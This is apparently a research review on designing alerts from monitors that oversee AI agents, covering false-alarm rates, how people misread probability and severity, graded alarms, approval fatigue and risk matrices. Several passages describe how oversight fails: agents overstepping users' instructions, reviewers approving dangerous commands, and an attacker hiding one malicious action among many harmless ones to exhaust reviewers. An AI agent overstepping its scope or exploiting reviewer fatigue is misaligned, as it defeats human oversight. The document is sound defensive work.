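Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A developer who measures false alarms per action will badly underestimate how many harmless tasks get interrupted.

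Setting a strict cut-off also takes a lot of harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at the highest score in a sample of harmless cases. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it, the developer needs at least 59 independent cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A 0.1% limit would require about 3,000. One of Gao's four settings had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so he set no cut-off and reported no result for that setting.

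In two of Gao's settings, adding a probe to a text-based monitor still raised detection at the 5% limit, from 38% to 64% and from 61% to 72%. The AgentDojo result comes from one small model and a single attack, with ten attempts at a task counted as one case.

### The same score in two deployments

PPV falls as the base rate falls, so even a well-chosen cut-off can leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of those.

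| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be good by the standards of current tests, the reviewer would open about 112 alerts for each real problem. At 0.1%, the reviewer would open about 12. Hall and Thompson's best auditors had a false-alarm rate of 5%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, audited a model judge that caught all 36 violations in a sample but wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the runs without violations. Those runs had already failed a mechanical check, so the judge might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary runs.

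Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a monitor that raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs of a customer-service agent, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained faults, the monitor's PPV could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Over the million actions above, a rate of 3.6% would mean about 36,000 false alarms.

Now suppose the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate moves to a deployment in which 10,000 of the million actions are bad, perhaps because the company is attacking its own agents to test them. The monitor catches 9,000 of them and raises 9,900 false alarms, for a PPV of 48%. The same alert is now about 50 times as likely to be real.

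Calibration doesn't carry over between deployments either. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set like Hu's, in which half the items are harmful. Among items that score 0.9, there are nine harmful ones for each harmless one. In a deployment where harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the same score corresponds to nine harmful actions for every 9,999 harmless ones, a probability of about 0.09%. Where one action in ten is harmful, it corresponds to 50%. In general:

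real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of harm in the deployment ÷ odds of harm in the test set)

This correction assumes that harmful actions look the same in both places, and that harmless ones do too. Gao's results give reason to doubt this. The correction also requires knowing the base rate in deployment, which is hard to measure when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average, and often none.

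A team can avoid estimating the base rate by recording how many of its own alerts are real at each score level. This works best when the monitor already has a low false-alarm rate. At the 0.1% rate, 300 checked alerts would include about 25 real ones, enough for a rough estimate of PPV. At the 1% rate, they would include about three, too few to tell a PPV of 0.5% from one of 2%.

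## Do people confuse how likely a harm is with how bad it is?

Even if a monitor accurately reports an 8% chance that customer records have leaked, a reviewer may treat the leak as more likely than that because it would be so bad. Psychologists call this the severity effect and have studied it since at least 1990, mostly with medical news and words such as "possibly". The effect is probably real, but it is often small and some studies don't find it.

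### The same words, a higher number

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked 85 undergraduates what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrases, such as "slight chance", to describe the chance of different conditions, such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. Their answers depended on how severe the condition seemed and how common they thought it was, but these two factors did not explain all of the variation.

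Base rates make this kind of study hard to interpret, because people read a phrase as a higher number when the event is common. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, even professional weather forecasters assigned higher numbers to words such as "possible" and "usually" in medical statements when the condition was more common. Severe illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones, so base rates can hide a severity effect or reverse it.

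Harris and Corner (2011) avoided this problem by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes their example, in which a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and would either make an island disappear or leave it safe behind high cliffs. People interpreted the phrase as a higher probability when the island would disappear.

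Patt and Schrag had reported the opposite in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. They argued that people expect a speaker to use stronger words for a worse event, and so discount those words. But they compared a hurricane with snow flurries, which also differ in how common they are.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies of lay readers, also found slightly lower estimates for severe events than for mild ones, the opposite of the severity effect. It pooled three studies for each combination of word and severity. Readers put a "rare" severe event at 10.1% and a "rare" mild one at 14.1%. For "common" events, the figures were 43.1% and 50.5%. This doesn't refute Harris and Corner, because readers may know that serious side effects are rarer, but it suggests that the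 severity effect is weak enough for such background knowledge to cancel it out.

### Is the speaker being tactful?

Bonnefon and Villejoubert offer a different explanation in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). When a doctor says "you will possibly go deaf", the patient may suspect that the doctor is fairly sure but is trying to be kind.

In one study, 810 adults in France imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and the same for deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23).

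Participants then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. For deafness, 60% chose tact, and for insomnia, 17% did. People who chose tact had read the word as a 71% to 74% chance, while people who chose uncertainty had read it as 55% to 57%. The larger share who chose tact for deafness is enough to explain about 7 points of the 8-point difference between the conditions. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave almost the same answer for each, 57% and 56%.

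The order of the questions weakens this argument, because someone who gave deafness a high number might then have picked "tact" to justify it.

Clelland's doctoral thesis, *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension* (2022), reports a similar comparison with different words. A doctor told 673 adults that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people suffer insomnia or deafness after taking a drug. More participants suspected the doctor of being tactful when the side effect was deafness (39.5%, against 30.8% for insomnia), but their estimates of their own risk did not differ significantly. The difference in estimates only just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.051), so this is weak evidence that severity has no effect on them. The result does show that people can suspect tact without raising their estimate by much.

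The suspicion is reasonable. In another of Clelland's experiments, 474 people chose how to report worrying test results, with options such as saying that "many" or "some" patients with these results have the disease. They chose "many" 26% of the time when writing to the patient's family doctor, but only 17% of the time when telling the patient in person, where they chose "some" more often.

If Bonnefon and Villejoubert are right, the severity effect should be weaker for alerts than for bad news from a doctor, because a reviewer has little reason to think that an alert is worded to spare anyone's feelings. Stating the probability as a number may not remove the effect, though. Clelland also gave 697 people the odds of catching a disease as a ratio, such as 1 in 7 or 10 in 70, and they judged infection more likely with Ebola than with Lyme disease, even when the odds were the same.

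### Forecasters who could report severity separately

Another explanation is that understating the chance of a severe harm can do more damage than overstating it. If a forecaster understates the chance of a deadly flood, people may die, whereas overstating it may only cause a needless evacuation. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability can therefore sensibly lean towards the higher figure. If this explanation is right, the severity effect should appear in what people write as well as in how they read.

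Liefgreen and colleagues tested this on 363 weather professionals and trainees in Southeast Asia, using a task similar to filling in an alert. Each participant saw the numerical likelihood of some impact from bad weather, then issued a warning by clicking a cell in a grid. The rows gave four levels of likelihood, from very low to high, and the columns gave four levels of severity, from minimal to severe. Participants could therefore mark an impact as severe without changing its likelihood.

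In the main study of 213 people, many participants chose higher likelihood rows on a risk grid for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability. Severity accounted for about 17% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Experience with risk grids and this kind of forecasting made no difference.

The effect was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In an earlier pilot with 150 people, it had appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that the language of the survey may explain the weaker results in Malaysia and the Philippines, but that doesn't explain why the pilot found the opposite pattern in Indonesia and the Philippines. When they used each participant's own severity rating instead of the intended one, higher severity went with higher likelihood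 in every country in both studies. That is a correlation, and some of it may come from people who tend to choose strong warnings in general.

The forecasters also read warnings this way. When they converted cells of the grid back into percentages, they gave higher figures for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row. The writer and the reader can each inflate the number without correcting for the other. Suppose whoever fills in alert B doubles its 8% because a leak would be critical, and the reviewer doubles it again to 32%. If the reviewer then multiplies that by the harm, severity is counted three times.

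Few participants seemed to know they were doing it. When asked directly, only 17% to 32% of participants in each country preferred a warning that raised likelihood along with severity. Their stated preferences did not predict their earlier behaviour.

An early warning can also affect a later one. Some scenarios had two forecasts, one three days before the event and one the day before. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters gave the second warning a higher likelihood if the first had been about a severe impact, even when the second forecast was otherwise identical. AI monitors may revise their alerts as an investigation goes on, so a reviewer who first saw "critical" might keep overrating the problem after the monitor downgrades it.

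Erring on the high side is defensible when a warning has only one scale and its writer is unsure of the probability, but these forecasters had two scales and a stated probability. Liefgreen and colleagues think that forecasts would ideally be well calibrated and unaffected by severity, so that each recipient could decide how much risk to accept. They add that forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and that some inflation can protect people when the probability is uncertain.

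### Does a high probability make a harm look worse?

The reverse error would be to see 95% on alert A and conclude that the formatting fault must be serious. Few studies appear to test this directly, but *Probable Cause* (Kupor, Laurin and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with consumers. People expected a product's more probable benefits and harms to be larger, and perceived them as larger, even when they had the same objective information about their size.

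Kupor and colleagues suggest this happens because people take a high probability as a sign of a powerful cause, and they expect a powerful cause to have large effects. For example, a drug that almost always causes a headache might seem likely to cause a bad one.

Reviewing alerts is very different from shopping, but the same reasoning could easily apply. A reviewer might take a high score to mean that the agent did something blatant, and assume that blatant acts are harmful. That guess would often be wrong with guard models, because their confidence is a poor guide to how severe the flagged act is.

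### Separate scales for evidence and likelihood

Two institutions have written rules to stop readers from confusing two kinds of uncertainty, likelihood and confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a separate scale for each. US intelligence agencies do the same under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for written analysis.

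The IPCC bases "confidence" on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees, and intelligence analysts base it on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. A monitor's "confidence" is a stated probability, which corresponds to likelihood on these scales rather than confidence. An analyst can, for example, have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

Both institutions define their likelihood words with numbers, but the numbers differ.

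| Likelihood term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 60% chance is called "likely" in intelligence analysis but not in IPCC climate reports. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

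The institutions differ on whether a writer can state likelihood and confidence together. The IPCC did so in its 2013 report, stating with medium confidence that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

Readers may still confuse the scales when a report separates them. Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, tested 41 intelligence analysts and a much larger number of non-experts. Both groups tended to respond to "low confidence" by moving their best estimate, when they should have widened the range of probabilities they considered plausible.

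Neither institution's pair of scales includes severity. Both pairs are useful evidence about whether people can keep two ratings separate, but the weather forecasters' grid more closely resembles an alert that reports both probability and harm.

### Would numbers help?

People do not always read a word as it is defined. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on the likelihood words in sentences from IPCC reports, and their answers departed from the official ranges even when they had the definitions available. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside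 the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels define "rare" as between 0.01% and 0.1%. Andreadis and colleagues found that lay readers took it to mean about 10% on average, at least 100 times too high, with individual answers ranging from 0% to 80%. The 8-point difference between deafness and insomnia looks small compared with that range, and a company that replaced its monitor's probabilities with undefined words would probably do more damage than the severity effect does.

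Numbers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis of ten studies, found that people who read verbal descriptions of side effects gave estimates 10 to 35 percentage points higher than people who read numbers. But 50% to 91% of the people who read numbers still gave a wrong answer.

In *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of both in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the intended probabilities than words alone. Adding words to the numbers brought no further improvement. Budescu's readers also did better when the numbers appeared.

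If an alert has to include a word for likelihood, the number should probably come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from Europe's food safety authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which people were asked to name an outcome that fitted a phrase. Those who read "unlikely" or "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to name outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the phrase meant "almost impossible". With "20% chance [unlikely]", answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. Alert B's 8% would be "very unlikely" on either institution's scale, and a reviewer who read those words first might close the alert.

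Stating the probability as a number can also protect trust in the monitor. When an event that a forecaster called improbable happens, people may decide the forecaster was wrong. *When unlikely outcomes occur* found that people's opinion of the forecaster changed least when the forecast was a number. If a monitor reports many possible problems at 8%, some will turn out to be real, and reviewers should not count those as its mistakes.

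Context can still influence how people interpret a numerical probability. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave participants experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events felt, using scales without numbers. The ratings changed with the context. A reviewer might repeat "8%" correctly and still feel that a leak is fairly likely.

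In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 language models assigned numbers to 11 probability expressions, and "possible" varied most between models. Two monitors built on different models could therefore use "possible" for different probabilities.

### From these readers to trained reviewers

Most of the participants in these studies were students, patients or members of the public. Andreadis and colleagues deliberately excluded health professionals. The studies of weather forecasters and intelligence analysts are the best available evidence that training doesn't prevent the confusion, but many of the forecasters were trainees or had little experience with this kind of warning, and there were only 41 analysts.

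The tasks also differed from a reviewer's work, because participants answered questionnaires about imagined events and didn't find out what happened. A reviewer may read hundreds of alerts from one monitor and learn which were real. That experience might correct the error, or make it worse if managers punish missed leaks more than wasted hours. The evidence on radiologists' phrases and from alarm experiments comes from people doing work more like a reviewer's.

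Decisions alone can't show whether a reviewer has confused probability with harm. In an experiment by Clelland with 621 people, more chose to protect themselves, for instance by getting vaccinated, when the disease was severe. That is sensible if the risk of infection is the same. Likewise, a reviewer is right to escalate a possible leak before an equally likely formatting error. The confusion would show only if the reviewer also reported that the leak was more likely.

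## Do graded alerts help reviewers respond?

With a yes/no alarm, every alert looks the same. A graded alarm has two or more alert levels, such as an amber "possibly faulty" and a red "faulty", so people can see which alerts are more likely to be real. In experiments, graded alarms usually cut the effort people waste on false alerts. They are less reliable at preventing missed problems, because people tend to ignore the lowest-level alerts, some of which are real.

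### The "cry wolf" effect

People who get many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured this effect in 56 students running a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked a container of product about every ten seconds. After a red light they had five seconds to decide whether to rework the container, and they couldn't check whether the alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. The students had practised with the system and knew its track record.

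By the second half of the experiment, the group whose alarms had a PPV of 10% acted on only about 16% of them, while the groups at 70% and 90% acted on almost all of theirs. An AI monitor that looks for rare problems could easily have a PPV below 10%, so its reviewers would be most like the 10% group.

Some people use probability matching, which means they respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe are real. This works badly if they can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 70% of alarms are real (a PPV of 70%), someone who responds to a random 70% of them makes the right decision 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they responded to every alarm.

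An average response rate can make matching look more common than it is. In the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The 16 who responded to some tended to do so a little more often than exact matching would predict.

Ignoring most alarms was reasonable in the low-PPV groups, because missing a fault was no worse for the students than making a needless repair. It would be a bad choice for alert B, the possible leak of customer records, because missing a real leak would do far more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm.

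### Adding levels to an alarm

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). People did a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal, and an automated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load, but only four people took part.

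Bustamante and Bliss (2005) ran a larger test in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students did flight-like tasks in two half-hour sessions, each with 100 engine alarms, 18 of them real. In one session, all the alarms looked alike. In the other, the system split them into 16 high-likelihood alarms, 14 of them real, and 84 low-likelihood alarms, 4 of them real. The students knew these rates and could look up the engine readings before deciding what to do.

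With the graded alarm, participants investigated 80% of the real alarms, up from 56%, and only 27% of the false ones, down from 54%. They improved most at catching real problems when they were busiest.

The students probably investigated a much smaller share of the real problems in the low-likelihood group, about one of the four. Their response rate to false alarms implies that they investigated about a quarter of the low-likelihood alarms, and real and false alarms in that group looked identical.

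The high-likelihood alarms were also red, higher-pitched and labelled "DANGER", while the others were yellow and labelled "WARNING". Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work suggesting that the likelihood of an alarm matters more to people than how urgent it looks, but their experiment can't separate the two. An AI alert labelled "danger" could also lead a reviewer to mistake high confidence for high severity.

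### How many levels?

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students do a similar chemical-plant task to compare alarm systems with one, two and three alert levels. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system raised 68 alerts. The table shows how many alerts the students acted on.

| System | Alert level | Alerts | Share real | Acted on |
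|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made the fewest wrong decisions with three alert levels and the most with the yes/no alarm. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. With three levels, about six of the 34 yellow alerts were real, but people acted on only one yellow alert in total.

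Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people were acting on red and amber alerts and ignoring yellow ones, which turned the three levels back into a yes/no alarm with a stricter cut-off. Their laboratory in Berlin later gave some students a yes/no alarm with that cut-off, so that 69% of its alarms were real. Those students missed fewer faults than users of the other systems. The stricter alarm left more faults unflagged, but the students acted on almost every alarm it raised, which more than made up for this.

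That is good evidence against adding a low alert level that everyone will ignore. It is weaker evidence for giving AI monitors a strict cut-off, because 30% of the containers were faulty and every mistake carried the same penalty. A reviewer of AI alerts may face one real problem in thousands of actions, and a strict cut-off would remove alert B.

Extra levels don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three alert levels over two when people watched for conflicts between aircraft. Those levels were based on the distance between the aircraft, so they reflected urgency more than likelihood.

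### When people can check an alert

A reviewer who doubts an AI alert can usually open the log. Manzey and colleagues gave students a similar option in three further experiments, letting them check an alarm against the underlying data, though checking interfered with their other work. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when it took more effort, but the result depended on how much other work the students had.

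Graded alerts can save time by helping people decide which alerts to check. When students in the Berlin laboratory were able to check alerts, those with a yes/no alarm checked 92% of them. Those with a two-level alarm checked 92% of the lower-level warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other red alarms without checking. Both groups made similarly few mistakes, and the group with two-level alarms got more of its other work done.

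Checking was easy in that experiment because people could tell whether a container was faulty from a quick look at a picture. A reviewer can spend much longer reading an agent's log and still be unsure.

### Security analysts

Security analysts already review alerts that are mostly false. One security operations centre collected 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks.

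In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts described what makes so many alarms useless to them. Many are technically correct but triggered by legitimate activity. If an employee copies a large database because a manager asked for it, for example, the alarm is right about the copying, and a higher confidence score wouldn't help the analyst. An alert about an agent has the same problem if it reports an export of customer records but omits the instruction that authorised it. Alahmadi and colleagues call for alarms that analysts can interpret, to speed up decisions and reduce burnout.

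*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a dissenting view from Kokulu and colleagues (2019), who argued that false positives have no significant effect on how security centres operate. Analysts' own accounts can't settle this, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses a real attack may never find out.

### Showing an AI's confidence

Unlike the levels in the alarm experiments, an AI's stated confidence may have no known track record, so people have to learn how far to trust it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether they can. Each of 200 participants completed 50 trials, in which they saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence, then judged whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no correct answer, so the confidence score was the only clue. After each judgment, participants were told whether they were right.

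Among people who saw scores that were systematically too high, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as for people who saw well-calibrated scores. People also learned to correct for scores that were too low. Reversed scores, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, were much harder to learn. Accuracy in that group reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never learned to use the scores properly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

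A reviewer may therefore be able to adjust to a monitor that always overstates its confidence, if someone tells them how the alerts turned out. This feedback is often late or missing, especially for alerts the reviewer dismissed. Also, the AI in the experiment was right half the time, so people saw plenty of both outcomes, but a reviewer whose monitor has a low PPV would see few real problems to learn from.

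*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which showing people a model's confidence helped them adjust their trust in it but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. One possible reason is that people replace their own judgment with the score. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This helped people who had been overconfident, but a reviewer who spotted something a monitor missed could become less sure of it after seeing a low score.

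### Do people catch dangerous agent actions?

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before taking it. These prompts work much like yes/no alarms, and most concern harmless actions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in an evaluation but not its purpose. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks very much like alert fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

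Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a practice environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But even if the true figure were three times 13.6%, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Reports from ordinary use suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

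Sending people fewer prompts may not help them block more harmful actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were prompted about every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. In another group, a model approved eight actions and sent the person the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. That group showed no improvement, blocking 53.9%.

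A third group wrote its own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me". These people approved 67% of the overstepping actions the agent then asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Some oversteps were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

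Better information seems to help reviewers more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices, but the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

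| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is unclear whether reorganising it helped, because after adjustment the difference between the last two rows could plausibly be zero. People also approved slightly fewer safe requests, down from 91.7% with the shortest prompt to 85.8% with the last one.

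Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, about three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. But the volunteers' task was to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is probably closer to everyday use.

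People may not realize they are missing problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants were often very confident when they missed a defect, and some saw evidence of one but misread it.

None of these experiments with agents compared graded alerts with yes/no alerts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what people do in real settings.

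### Can more alerts make a system less safe?

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary alert makes them more likely to miss a later, real one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Each action got a risk score from 0 to 100, with fixed rules scoring the clear cases and a language model scoring the rest. Actions below a cut-off ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability fell as the work piled up:

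reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond the reviewer's capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, this reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the cut-off to find the safest share of actions to escalate.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
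|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of harmless actions, hiding the malicious one among 50 of them gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

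These results depend on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fit to data from real people. A fresh reviewer in this model never makes a mistake, so without fatigue, escalating everything would let no danger through. With a gentler curve, the best share to escalate could be much closer to 100%.

Turan also measured how well three language-model personas, acting as reviewers, agreed about which actions are risky, and found a kappa of 0.52. One persona was instructed to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Much of that disagreement presumably came from the instructions, so the kappa is weak evidence of how well human reviewers would agree.

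Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, which supports the direction of the curve. But they caught about 17% even early in a session, while Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything. For reviewers like the testers, cutting the number of prompts might prevent some of the decline, but most dangerous commands would still get through.

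## Should likelihood and severity be combined into one priority?

A monitor can combine confidence and severity into a single priority number, which is useful for sorting the alerts waiting for review. Each alert should still show confidence and severity separately, because a reviewer who sees only the combined number can't tell how likely the problem is or how bad it would be.

### Expected loss

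Multiplying the two gives the expected loss:

expected loss = probability that the problem is real × harm if it is real

Suppose a company rates the severity of a formatting error at 1 and the severity of a leak of customer records at 1,000. Alert A, which is 95% likely to be a real formatting error, has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Alert B, which is 8% likely to be a real leak, has an expected loss of 0.08 × 1,000 = 80. B ranks higher even though it is probably a false alarm.

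That order is right if both alerts take about the same time to check and checking them promptly would prevent the harm. If B took 100 times as long as A, the reviewer would prevent more harm per hour by checking alerts like A.

Security teams want this kind of ranking. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 600 cybersecurity professionals, 63% of whom couldn't act on the large number of alerts they received. Respondents asked for "a risk-based and prioritized list of actions".

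The order depends heavily on the severity numbers, however, and someone has to choose them.

| Severity of A | Severity of B | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 80 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.32 | A |

The last row shows the result when a company numbers its severity levels from 1 for "low" to 4 for "critical" and multiplies likelihood by those numbers. This treats a leak of customer records as only four times as bad as a formatting error, which the company probably didn't intend.

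Reviewers also can't recover likelihood and severity from expected loss alone. A value of 80 could mean an 8% chance of a harm rated 1,000 or an 80% chance of a harm rated 100. In the first case the reviewer might check the network logs before alarming anyone, and in the second the reviewer might do better to stop the agent at once.

A company that stores only the product also can't correct it later. If it finds that only 2% of the alerts marked 8% are real, B's expected loss should fall from 80 to 20, but the company can't make that correction without knowing which alerts were marked 8%.

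### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplication. This is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

The simplest grid has two scales that run from 0 to 1, each split at 0.5. Alerts that are high on both scales go in the top band, alerts that are low on both go in the bottom band, and the rest go in the middle. An alert with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.45 has an expected loss of 0.41 and goes in the middle band. The reviewer would open it after an alert at 0.51 on both scales, which goes in the top band even though its expected loss is only 0.26.

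The errors get worse when likely problems tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely, as with A and B. Suppose the probability and severity of every alert add up to 0.75. An alert with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 goes in the middle band, with an expected loss of 0.035. One with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 goes in the bottom band, with an expected loss of 0.14. Every alert in the middle band has an expected loss no higher than that of any alert in the bottom band. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these, because ranking them at random would be better.

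Adding more cells reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proof, points out that risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges. Some cells will therefore always contain risks that belong in different bands.

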